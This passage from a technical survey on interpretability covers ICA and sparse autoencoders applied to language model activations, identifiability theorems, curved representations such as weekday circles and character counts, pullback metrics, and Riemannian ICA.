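To test whether people could interpret the components, Liu and Han drew 50 at random from each model, leaving out those that had not settled. Expert annotators studied the strongest examples of each component and proposed a label. They then wrote new sentences that should activate the component, and similar ones that should not. For example, "I went outside to play after I finished my homework" gave the "after" component a score of −22.4, and replacing "after" with "when" reduced this to −1.0. Only the size of the score matters,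 because ICA leaves the sign arbitrary.

The annotators labelled 142 of the 150 components, 127 of them with high confidence. The largest group, 54 components, responded mainly to particular words. Others responded to phrases, sentence structure, spelling or the general subject. One Gemma component, for instance, responded when a text referred back to one of two alternatives it had just introduced.

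The failures to interpret components fit ICA theory well. In Liu and Han's list of the sampled components, ten have an excess kurtosis between −1.2 and 1.2. The annotators labelled only one of these with high confidence and could make no sense of six, while only two of the other 140 were unclear. Linear ICA has little information for choosing axes among nearly Gaussian components, so some of these ten may be arbitrary mixtures.

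Another expert then checked the 127 high-confidence labels with newly written sentences, and found full support for 121 and partial support for 6, rejecting none. The expert often made labels more precise, for example by narrowing "Scientific research, Citation" to the full stop after a title in a list of scientific references.

These are good results for a random sample, and the matched sentences make them more convincing than labels based on top examples alone. But the second expert knew the original label, which could have encouraged agreement. The audit also had no comparison group of SAE features or random directions, so it can't show that ICA components are easier to interpret than either. Liu and Han describe the labels as working hypotheses.

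A single word can activate a mixture of components. Liu and Han gave GPT-2 a paragraph that uses "bank" four times, twice for a financial institution and twice for the edge of a river. In the embeddings, all four uses have the same components. In later layers, the first river bank activates components for water, places and sitting, while the financial banks activate components for finance and organizations. There is no single "river or money" axis. The last river bank also activates financial components, because the model has processed the preceding words "first a bank with counters, accounts, and vaults, then a" but not yet the explanation that this bank is made of earth.

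### Comparison with SAE features

ICA takes much less computing power than training SAEs. Liu and Han cite Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text, and the whole project used more than a fifth as much computing power as training GPT-3.

They compared usefulness with two tests from SAEBench, a public benchmark for SAEs. The sparse probing test measures how well a concept, such as news articles about world affairs, can be recognized from a few features. It picks the features that best separate these articles from others, trains a linear classifier on them, and measures its accuracy on new articles. Across eight data sets, ICA was competitive with the published SAEs and consistently better than PCA. When neither method discards dimensions, the outputs of PCA and ICA contain the same information, so ICA's advantage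 over PCA probably comes from its choice of axes.

The other test, targeted probe perturbation, deletes the features most associated with one class. If the features are good, deleting them should impair recognition of that class without affecting the others. ICA did better than SAEs when a small or moderate number of features were deleted, but SAEs matched or beat it when the number was large. An SAE has many more features, so deleting the same number removes a much smaller share of them. Liu and Han caution that the test is sensitive to its settings and that its results should not be judged in isolation.

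The overlap between ICA components and SAE features is well above chance, but most ICA components have no close counterpart among the SAE features. For each of 50 sampled ICA components per model, Liu and Han found the closest direction in an SAE dictionary. Each model's median cosine similarity was between 0.42 and 0.44, and the highest similarity was about 0.7. The closest of 30,000 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.15.

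In a sentence about a visit to a bank, SAE features mostly peaked at single tokens, while an ICA component related to finance stayed active through "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". Liu and Han recommend ICA for a quick first look at a model, not as a replacement for SAEs. ICA's main limitation is that it can't return more components than the activations have dimensions.

### Why the scores cannot be independent sources

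Row normalization rules out exact independence in any layer that keeps all its components, because every normalized vector has length 1 and so lies on a sphere. With only two activations, for example, if one is 0.6, the other must be 0.8 or −0.8.

Changing the axes doesn't remove this constraint. Let $\mu$ be the average normalized vector, $s$ the ICA scores, and $D$ the matrix whose columns are the components' directions. Every data point then satisfies

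$$\lVert \mu + Ds \rVert^2 = 1 .$$

If we know all the scores except one, this is a quadratic equation for the last, with at most two solutions. If the scores were independent, those solutions would be the same whatever the other scores were, so the last score could only ever take two values. The corners of a cube, for example, lie on a sphere and have independent coordinates. Scores that vary continuously therefore cannot be independent. The argument doesn't apply to layers that keep fewer components, because projecting a sphere onto fewer dimensions fills in its interior, just as the shadow of a globe is a solid disc.

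This dependence can be very slight. If the squares of 768 scores have equal variances and always add up to 1, the average correlation between two squares is about −0.001. But normalization can also create stronger dependence. If the original activations were a linear mixture of independent sources, normalization would keep the mixing directions but divide all the sources for a token by the same number, which can make them dependent.

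The subject matter of texts is probably a greater obstacle to independence. One GPT-2 layer has a component for finance and another for currencies. Whitening makes their scores uncorrelated, but both are likely to be active in the same texts and inactive in others. The survey raises the same objection and adds that a network probably represents more features than it has dimensions, which would also violate the assumptions of ordinary ICA. These violations don't make the components less useful. In 2009, Daubechies and colleagues argued that ICA did not select for independence even in brain imaging, where it was already popular.

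### Finding the same components after retraining

ICA might still choose the same axes after every training run, even if no independent sources exist. Nelson and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind. Suppose the activations from two runs differ only by an invertible linear map and an error of at most $\epsilon$. After whitening and ICA, they agree up to order and sign, with an error of at most

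$$\epsilon' = K\epsilon + K'\epsilon^2 ,$$

where $K$ and $K'$ do not depend on $\epsilon$.

The proof traces the error through the two stages of ICA. The first stage, whitening, can amplify the error if the activations vary very little in some direction. The rotation found in the second stage shifts only slightly, provided the measure of non-Gaussianity has a sharp peak at that rotation.

The theorem therefore assumes that the measure of non-Gaussianity has a sharp peak that is unique apart from the order and sign of the components, which is not the case for Gaussian activations. It does not require independent sources, so it concerns only statistical identifiability. In practice, the measure may also have many local peaks in hundreds of dimensions, and FastICA could stop at a different one in each run.

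Nelson and colleagues tested how well ICA aligns pairs of separately trained networks, including two pairs of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in missing parts of images. The table shows the average difference between the activations of the two networks in each pair, as a share of the largest distance between any two activation vectors.

| Networks | Matching coordinates one to one | ICA, then matching | Best rotation and scaling |
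|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (language) | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 |
| Masked autoencoders, pair A | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 |
| Masked autoencoders, pair B | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 |
| ResNet-18 (image classifier) | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 |

The best rotation comes from comparing the two networks directly, while ICA processes each network separately. ICA achieved 59% of the best rotation's improvement for pair A but only 25% for the language model, so many of the language model's ICA components must differ between the two runs. These differences were measured on the training data and might be larger on new data.

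### Recovering known factors in images

Nelson and colleagues connected the components to true sources by adding assumptions about how the data arise. ICA on an autoencoder's activations approximately recovers the sources if they are independent and non-Gaussian, the mixing and the decoder both nearly preserve local distances, and the autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly.

The guarantee is very loose. For three latents, the constant $c_D$ in their earlier error bound is about 18.8, so the bound is smaller than the full width of the representation only if the distortion is below about 0.14%. The white square from earlier sections, with a half-side between 0.1 and 0.5, is far outside this range, even though the theorem for conformal maps guarantees exact recovery. Still, in small autoencoders for handwritten digits, separate training runs agreed more closely when the decoder distorted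 distances less, which is the trend the theory predicts.

The researchers then trained ordinary autoencoders on four sets of images with known factors and applied ICA to the activations. The table shows modularity, which reaches its maximum of 1 when each coordinate carries information about only one factor. The beta-VAE and beta-TCVAE are the disentanglement methods from the 2010s, and QLAE is a newer method whose latents take only discrete values.

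| Method | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Autoencoder with ICA | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Beta-VAE | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Beta-TCVAE | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| QLAE | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

ICA made a large difference on three of the four sets but almost none on MPI3D, which contains photographs of a real robot arm. QLAE did better on every set, though Nelson and colleagues describe their own results as state of the art.

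The scores are a best case, because the researchers used the known factors to select the best training settings. The procedure also differs from the theorem's, because they gave the autoencoders twice as many latents as factors and skipped whitening to avoid amplifying noise in the unused latents. Still, the experiment is the most direct evidence in these studies that ICA on a network's activations can recover true factors.

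### A test on cell images

Nelson and colleagues also applied ICA to OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. Biologists use such images to detect the effects of disabling a gene. But images from different experiments vary for technical reasons, such as a change of microscope, and these batch effects can hide the biological effects.

The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish altered cells from normal ones and tested them on plates of cells left out of training. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random image of altered cells above a random image of normal ones, where guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over six genes, the score was 0.69 with the original activations, 0.72 after whitening, and 0.73 after whitening and ICA. A random rotation of the whitened activations gave 0.70.

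The random rotation is a useful control because it contains the same information as the ICA components. The axes matter because these classifiers use decision trees, which examine one coordinate at a time. ICA also concentrated the information about the altered genes in fewer coordinates. The improvement over whitening was small but occurred for all six genes. The test is evidence that the axes are useful, but it does not show whether they match separate biological causes, because nobody knows the true sources of these images.

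### SAEs and the problem of more concepts than dimensions

Unlike ordinary ICA, an SAE can have many more features than the activations have dimensions. This brings back the ambiguity of overcomplete ICA. Two SAEs might learn the same dictionary of directions but use different entries to describe the same activation vector. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that this can happen even when both SAEs reconstruct the data equally well.

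The construction places four directions in one plane. Suppose, ignoring their lengths, that the directions are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$. The vector $(3,3)$ equals both $3(1,0) + 3(0,1)$ and $(2,1) + (1,2)$, so an SAE that allows two active features could choose either pair. The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but it does not show that training produces them.

They also proved a positive result. Let $D$ be the dictionary, and let $z$ be a vector of feature activities, most of which are zero. The main condition is that

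$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for a small $\delta$, so that features used together point in nearly perpendicular directions. This resembles a standard condition from compressed sensing, but it has to hold only for features that are active in one of two observed data points. Checking every possible combination would be infeasible. If features also occur in sufficiently varied combinations and the reconstruction error is low, two trained SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and activities, up to order and sign. The guarantee covers agreement between runs and not recovery of true concepts.

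While translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, they found that one of their assumptions about variety was too weak, so they replaced it with a stronger one and repaired the proof.

They compared a standard SAE with three modified versions, each with 4,096 features, 40 of them active at a time. One version allowed features to have negative as well as positive activity. Another added a penalty that pushes the dictionary toward meeting the condition, and the last also had a more powerful encoder. The table shows the average overlap between the active features of two separately trained SAEs, which is the number active in both divided by the number active in either.

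| SAE version | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M (language) | DINOv2 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Negative activity allowed | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| With dictionary penalty | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| With penalty and stronger encoder | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

In the language model, an overlap of 0.40 means that two standard SAEs share about 23 of the 40 features each activates for a typical token. Allowing negative activity raised this to about 31. The full set of changes gave almost perfect agreement on synthetic data, which was built from a true dictionary. On real activations, these changes gave lower agreement than the standard SAE, slightly for the language model and much more for the image model, even though they gave the lowest reconstruction error on both networks. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions.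 Real activations may also have a less clean sparse structure than the synthetic data.

### Isolating known concepts in sentences

A feature that appears in several runs may still not follow a single concept. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this for SAEs in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using artificial sentences with known voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment and subject area. They could also make two properties, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often. They trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, along with probes, which are linear classifiers trained on labelled examples.

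Most SAE features carried information about only one of the four concepts, but each concept was spread over many features. A classifier usually needed about ten features to reach full accuracy. An analyst who finds a feature for past tense may have found only part of the network's information about tense. Probes identified the concepts much better than SAEs did, unless two concepts were almost perfectly correlated in the training data. Mueller and colleagues conclude that anyone who already knows which concepts to look for should use labelled examples.

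Mueller and colleagues then changed the activity of the best feature for each concept and measured the effect on all four concepts. Changing a feature that had seemed specific to one concept often affected several. A feature can therefore reliably indicate a concept without being a good way to change that concept alone. Yet changing two features together had roughly the effect predicted from changing each separately. Mueller and colleagues did not include ICA, and Liu and Han's tests did not use sentences with several known properties, so it remains unclear whether ICA components would separate such concepts any better.

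## Curved representations and the distances that can be identified, 2018 to 2026

Linear ICA looks for one straight direction for each source, but some concepts can't be represented along a straight line. Consecutive days of the week are equally far apart, including Sunday and Monday, and seven points can have this spacing on a circle but not on a line.

### A circle has no preferred axes

Suppose a network represents an angle $\varphi$ by two activations, $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$, and every angle is equally likely. The activations are uncorrelated, because $\cos\varphi\sin\varphi$ averages to zero. They are still strongly dependent, because their squares always add up to 1.

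Whitening multiplies both activations by $\sqrt2$. The projection of the whitened data onto a direction at angle $t$ is then

$$y = \sqrt2\,(\cos\varphi\cos t + \sin\varphi\sin t) = \sqrt2\,\cos(\varphi - t).$$

Subtracting $t$ from a uniform angle gives another uniform angle, so $y$ has the same distribution in every direction. Its average fourth power is $4 \times \tfrac38 = 1.5$, so its excess kurtosis is always −1.5. Negentropy and any other measure of non-Gaussianity are also the same in every direction.

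The data are far from Gaussian, but ICA has no basis for choosing one pair of axes over another. Comon's theorem doesn't apply, because no rotation makes the coordinates independent. FastICA with the kurtosis rule would stop after one step and return whatever random direction it started from. Kurtosis would be equally uninformative for seven equally likely points spaced evenly around the circle, since it is again exactly −1.5 in every direction.

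*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a multidimensional feature as irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together.

### Weekdays and months in language models

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features by grouping similar SAE directions, then reconstructing activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, they found groups in which the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Of 1,000 groups, the days ranked 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th on a combined score for irreducibility.

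To test whether models use the circles, they asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday. They moved the activation for the named day to another day's position on the circle and set everything else at that token to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations. Having a circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it, since GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly.

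The experiment shows that the circle carries the day named in the question, but not that the model finds the answer by turning the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses a different method for questions such as which month is six months after August. In its middle layers, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activations into an ordinary addition problem, the model produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. The model does use circles to calculate the sum, but they repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, not every 12 as a circle of months would.

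In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether the positions between two days mean anything. They fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for each day in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation along this curve shifted the model's answer gradually from one day to the next, whereas moving it in a straight line made the probability jump between days that are not neighbours.

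They also fitted a curve through the model's output probabilities and tested which distances between activations best matched distances along that curve. The table shows the correlations.

| Concept | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

These results come from layer 28 of 32, close to the output. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the activation along the weekday curve at layer 2, so that most of the network could process the change. The output now barely changed near each day and switched quickly between days, as if the circle held seven separate states.

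Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim then looked for anything encoded in the gaps between days. Engels and colleagues had noticed that phrases such as "very early" and "very late" shift a day's activation towards its neighbours, which suggested that the gaps might encode the time of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim found the same shifts, but phrases such as "notably dusty" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute, while an equally large step off the circle changed it by one to two hours. When a sentence was ambiguous between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle rather than around it.

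Activations from ordinary web text seemed to fill the gaps at first, but the points gathered into seven clusters when the researchers put all seven days into each excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The surrounding text had mostly shifted the whole circle without rotating it.

This is good evidence that the weekday circle is an arrangement of seven states rather than a continuous variable. But weekdays are the easiest case for that conclusion, since there are only seven. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim leave concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, for later work.

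### A curve for counting characters

The evidence that a model uses a curve is stronger for character counts. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of a fixed width. The model has to count the characters since the last break, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits.

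The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions contained 95% of the variance among these averages, which traced a twisting curve. A linear probe could still predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the representations of a quantity lie along a line.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a curve suits the model better than a straight line. With 150 counts on a straight line, either the largest would need enormous activations or neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart. A curve also allows comparison by rotation. Some of the model's attention heads, which compare tokens with one another, rotate the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The match is then strongest when the line of text is almost full. Several heads do this with different offsets, and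 together they estimate the remaining space precisely.

Deleting the six-dimensional subspace made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count within this subspace also changed whether the model broke the line. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* tracked a similar curve as a small network trained. Deleting the subspace had no effect early on, but did increasing damage as the curve formed.

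### Describing a curve with straight directions

Each point on a curve in a six-dimensional subspace can also be written as a combination of six fixed directions. A point on a circle, for example, is $\cos\varphi$ times one direction plus $\sin\varphi$ times another. Engels and colleagues accept that their features are linear in this sense. Gurnee and colleagues found ten dictionary features that together reproduced the counting curve closely. Each feature was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and usually two were active at once. Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same thing. For weekdays, seven separate directions might be a better description than a curve.

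The list of directions learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't show how they combine to represent a curved feature. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) showed in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that an SAE can represent such a feature in two tidy ways. A small fixed group of directions can span the space that contains the curve, or many directions can each cover a short stretch of it. Trained SAEs usually did something in between, with redundant directions covering overlapping and irregular parts of the curve.

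This could explain several known problems. Two training runs can cut the same curve into different pieces, which fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable SAE directions span much the same subspace in every run. Strengthening one direction pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it. A label based on one piece may miss the concept that the whole group represents.

Gurnee and colleagues could fit a curve because they knew in advance that the variable was a character count, and they note that this is difficult for concepts without an obvious scale. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also found purely linear descriptions inadequate for a language model's estimates, even where a linear method worked locally, but it found this only in tasks about numbers.

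### The pullback metric

When a representation has no natural axes, the distances within it may still be meaningful. The usual way to measure them is a pullback metric, which Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg applied to deep generative models in 2018. Let $f$ be a smooth map and $J$ its matrix of first derivatives at a point. A small step $dz$ changes the output by $J\,dz$, which has squared length

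$$\lVert J\,dz\rVert^2 = dz^\top g\,dz, \qquad g = J^\top J.$$

The matrix $g$ is the pullback metric. It measures a step in the input of $f$ by the change the step causes in the output.

For example, suppose the data are the width and height of rectangles, and a model's two latent variables are the width $w$ and the ratio $q$ of height to width. The decoder is $f(w, q) = (w,\, wq)$. For a rectangle of width 1 and height 2,

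$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad g = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A step of 0.1 in $w$ has squared length $5 \times 0.01 = 0.05$, so its length is 0.22, which is the distance from a 1 by 2 rectangle to a 1.1 by 2.2 rectangle. A step of 0.1 in $q$ has length 0.1. The two steps are equally long in the latent coordinates, but the first changes the rectangle more than twice as much. The off-diagonal entries are not zero because both steps make the rectangle taller.

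A decoder gives a metric on the latent space, as in this example. An encoder gives a metric on the data space, under which two images are close if they produce similar activations in the network. *Beyond Local Linearity* (Szymkowiak, Pałubicki and Adamczewski, 2026) describes two limits of encoder metrics. Most image encoders have fewer activations than there are pixel values, so some changes to an image leave the activations unchanged to first order and have length zero. The metric also describes only small changes. In every trained encoder tested in the paper, the activations responded to small random changes as strongly as the metric predicted, to larger ones more strongly than predicted, and to very large ones less strongly than predicted.

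### Distances that survive retraining

Syrota and colleagues proved that distances under a decoder's pullback metric are identifiable even when the latent variables are not. They make four assumptions:

- The latent space is compact, meaning closed and bounded.
- The decoder never gives two latent vectors the same output.
- Every small step in the latent space changes the output to first order, so $J$ has full column rank.
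- All decoders that the model allows produce the same set of outputs.

Suppose two trained models, $a$ and $b$, give the same data distribution. Let $T = f_b^{-1}\circ f_a$ be the map that takes a latent vector in model $a$ to the vector in model $b$ with the same output. Then $f_a = f_b \circ T$, and the chain rule gives $J_a = J_b J_T$, where $J_T$ is the derivative matrix of $T$. The metrics therefore satisfy

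$$g_a = J_a^\top J_a = J_T^\top\, g_b\, J_T .$$

By this equation, a step $dz$ in model $a$ has the same length as the corresponding step $J_T\,dz$ in model $b$. Lengths of curves, shortest distances, angles, volumes and curvature must therefore also be the same in both models. This is true even if $T$ is the distance-dependent twist that makes nonlinear ICA ambiguous.

In the rectangle example, a second model might use width and height as its latent variables. Its metric is the identity matrix. The step that increased $w$ by 0.1 in the first model becomes $(0.1, 0.2)$, which again has length 0.22.

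However, Syrota and colleagues showed that straight-line distances in the latent space are identifiable only if the decoder's outputs form a surface without curvature, as they do under isometric mixing.

To test the theory, the researchers trained 30 models from different random starts and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. For every pair, they divided the standard deviation of the 30 distances by their mean. They did this for a model of handwritten digits that satisfied all four assumptions, and for a variational autoencoder of faces whose decoder might give two latent vectors the same output. In both cases, geodesic distances varied less between models than straight-line distances did.

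The $t$-statistics for the difference were −8.64 for digits and −22.33 for faces. The reported $p$-values are 1.00 because the researchers used "geodesic distances vary less" as the null hypothesis, so they don't indicate a failure. The statistics overstate the certainty, since all 100 pairs come from the same 30 models. Each geodesic distance also requires its own optimization, which adds computation.

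### What the distances depend on

The theorem works because we measure distances in the data space, where retraining has no effect. The distances therefore depend on the metric $G$ we choose for the data space, since the pullback metric is $J^\top G J$.

Syrota and colleagues reply that most data come with units of measurement, and that stating the choice makes an analysis more transparent. This is convincing for widths and heights but less so for images. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) points out that distances computed from pixel values match human perception poorly and are very sensitive to changes that people can't see. The choice is also unclear for classifiers, which have no decoder that rebuilds the data. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) considers measuring changes in a classifier's output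 scores, among other options.

The theorem also doesn't cover the metric of an encoder. Rescaling a neuron and compensating in the output vectors changes this metric but not the network's predictions. A metric based on the predictions stays the same under this rescaling. Wurgaft and colleagues tried a related approach, searching for activations that would make Llama's output probabilities follow their natural curve. The resulting paths resembled the curve through the activations, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 for weekdays, compared with 0.42 for straight lines.

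Reliable distances don't determine coordinate axes. Syrota and colleagues acknowledge that their latent space has no preferred coordinate system, which makes it hard to divide into independent factors. Riemannian ICA chooses directions at one point by combining the metric with the data density. It does this using normal coordinates and a matrix that Cunningham calls the disentanglement tensor.

### Independent factors with coupled geometry

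Statistical independence and geometric separation are different properties. Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, illustrate this with pictures of a coloured object on a black background. The object's hue and its scale $s$ vary independently. Changing the hue alters every pixel of the object, so the size of the change in the picture grows with the square root of the object's area, which is proportional to $s$. Changing the scale alters only a thin band around the edge, so its effect grows with the square root of the perimeter, which is proportional to $\sqrt s$. The pullback metric is then

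$$g = \begin{pmatrix} A s^2 & 0 \\ 0 & B s \end{pmatrix},$$

with constants $A$ and $B$. When $s$ doubles, the effect of a change in hue doubles, while the effect of a change in scale increases by only 41%.

The two factors are statistically independent, but their geometry is coupled. As with the position and size of the white square, relabelling each factor separately cannot give a local isometry, although a suitable relabelling of scale gives a conformal map.

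Hue also wraps around, so a scale from 0 to 1 has to cut the circle of hues somewhere. Colours just either side of the cut look almost the same but have coordinates at opposite ends of the scale.

FactoMap arranges 800 prototype images on a lattice whose shape the user chooses. For each training image, it moves the closest prototype and that prototype's neighbours on the lattice towards the image, so neighbouring prototypes become similar. A flat grid gives both hue and scale two ends, while a cylinder lets hue wrap around. A cone with its tip cut off also lets hue wrap around, and gives it a longer circumference for larger objects. The cone separated hue from scale best.

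The team also compared FactoMap with a beta-VAE by measuring, from 0 to 1, how much information the best single coordinate carried about each factor. FactoMap scored 0.89 for hue, against 0.67 for the beta-VAE, but the beta-VAE did better on scale, with 0.87 against 0.78. Moving along FactoMap's hue axis produced every colour, while the closest equivalent in the beta-VAE covered only part of the colour circle. The two methods had nearly equal overall disentanglement scores, which did not reveal this failure.

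The experiment shows that the right shape helps, but not how to find it, because the researchers knew both factors and supplied the cone themselves. They also tested only two factors at a time. The shape is hard to discover from local measurements because a short stretch of a circle is indistinguishable from a short stretch of a line. The metric near one image is therefore not enough to tell whether a factor eventually returns to its starting point.

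## Riemannian independent component analysis, May 2026

Edmond Cunningham's Riemannian ICA (RICA) starts from a single data point and finds a set of directions in which to vary it. It is not meant to find a factor's global shape. It takes a probability density for the data and a metric on the data space as inputs. Unlike earlier forms of ICA, it needs no mixing function that covers all the data.

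### Factors of variation as geodesics

Suppose an ICA model has produced the data point $x_0 = f(s_0)$. If we change source $i$ and hold the others fixed, the data point moves along the curve

$$x(t) = f(s_0 + t\,e_i),$$

where $e_i$ is the $i$-th unit vector. For a picture of the white square, one such curve shifts the square and another enlarges it. To interpret a single picture, an analyst needs only the curves through that picture.

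We can describe these curves without using $f$. Let $h$ be the inverse of $f$. We measure each small step in the data by how far it moves the latent vector $h(x)$, as in the pullback metric of the previous section. Straight lines are the shortest paths in the latent space, so the matching curves in the data space are geodesics. Cunningham therefore defines a factor of variation at $x_0$ as a geodesic through $x_0$. With this definition, the metric no longer has to come from an ICA model.

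This definition requires invertibility only near $x_0$. Under any smooth metric, each point close to $x_0$ lies on exactly one short geodesic from $x_0$, so its direction and distance from $x_0$ identify it. For example, a continuous invertible map can turn a short arc of the circle of hues into a line, but not the whole circle.

### The density and the metric

Cunningham's main motivation is to use metrics from pretrained encoders. An encoder's pullback metric is degenerate if it gives some steps in the data length zero. The remedy is to blend it with the Euclidean metric. For example, suppose the data have two coordinates and the encoder's only activation is $x_1 + x_2$, so the step $(1,-1)$ has length zero. A blend of 90% encoder metric and 10% Euclidean metric is

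$$0.9\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 0.1\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The step $(1,-1)$ now has squared length 0.2, compared with 3.8 for $(1,1)$. Steps that change the activation are still much longer, but every step has some length.

The density $p_x$ must have a formula that we can differentiate twice. In one illustration, Cunningham smooths a cloud of points into a density. Another uses a normalizing flow, a neural network that learns a density through an invertible map.

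A learned density $q$ can also supply the metric. The Monge metric,

$$g = I + \alpha^2\, \nabla\log q\,(\nabla\log q)^\top,$$

adds length to any step that changes the log density, with $\alpha$ setting the strength of the effect. A step across the edge of a cluster is then longer than an equal Euclidean step along the edge.

### Exponential and logarithmic maps

The exponential map $\exp_{x_0}$ turns an arrow at $x_0$ into a data point. It follows the geodesic that starts in the arrow's direction, for a distance equal to the arrow's length. The logarithmic map $\log_{x_0}$, its inverse, takes a nearby data point and returns the arrow that leads there.

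*Intrinsic Statistics on Riemannian Manifolds* (Pennec, 2006) explains that, for a sphere, we can picture this as rolling the sphere onto its tangent plane at $x_0$, so that the great circles through $x_0$ become straight lines. The United Nations emblem shows a world map of this kind, centred on the North Pole. The map preserves distances from the pole but usually distorts distances between other places. For example, the equator of a sphere of radius 1 has length $2\pi \approx 6.3$. It lies at distance $\pi/2$ from the pole, so on the map it becomes a circle with circumference $\pi^2 \approx 9.9$.

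The logarithmic map isn't defined on the whole sphere. Every arrow of length $\pi$ at the North Pole leads to the South Pole, so the South Pole has no unique logarithm. The injectivity radius at $x_0$ is the largest radius within which different arrows always lead to different points. It is $\pi$ on this sphere and infinite in flat space.

The exponential and logarithmic maps have simple formulas on a sphere. For a general metric, a computer finds the exponential map by solving the geodesic equation. For the logarithmic map, it can search for the curve of least energy between two points and take that curve's initial velocity.

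### Normal coordinates

To turn an arrow into a list of numbers, we must choose axes at $x_0$. RICA uses axes that are perpendicular and have length 1 under the metric. If these axes are the columns of a matrix $J$, the condition is

$$J^\top g\, J = I,$$

with $g$ evaluated at $x_0$. The normal coordinates of a data point $x$ are then

$$s = J^{-1}\log_{x_0}(x).$$

The base point $x_0$ is the origin, and straight lines through it are geodesics. At the origin, the metric is the identity matrix and its first derivatives are zero, so curvature appears only in the second derivatives.

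The coordinates $s$ replace the sources, and the inverse formula $x = \exp_{x_0}(Js)$ replaces the mixing function. If the metric comes from an ICA model's own invertible encoder, the normal coordinates are $h(x) - h(x_0)$ up to a rotation or reflection, so the same curves are straight in RICA and ordinary ICA.

The condition on $J$ still allows any rotation, since $JQ$ satisfies it whenever $J$ does and $Q$ is orthogonal. Linear ICA has the same ambiguity after whitening. RICA must determine the rotation from the density.

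### Independence at one point

Ideally, the normal coordinates would be statistically independent throughout some region around $x_0$. Cunningham points out that such a region may not exist, and that we don't know in advance which combinations of metric and density rule it out. RICA therefore tests a weaker condition.

If coordinates are independent and their densities are smooth, the Hessian of their log density is diagonal everywhere. Pointwise disentanglement requires this only at the origin:

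$$\frac{\partial^2 \log p_s}{\partial s\,\partial s^\top}(0) \ \text{ is diagonal.}$$

To find axes that satisfy this condition, we need to calculate the Hessian from the density and the metric. The change-of-variables formula splits the log density into two parts:

$$\log p_s(s) = \log \rho(s) + \tfrac12 \log\det g_s(s).$$

Here $\rho$ is the density relative to volume, and $g_s$ is the metric written in normal coordinates.

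### Density relative to volume

An ordinary density measures probability per unit of the coordinates, so it changes when the coordinates do. The factor $\sqrt{\det g}$ converts a small volume in the coordinates into the volume measured by the metric. Dividing by this factor gives

$$\rho = \frac{p_x}{\sqrt{\det g}},$$

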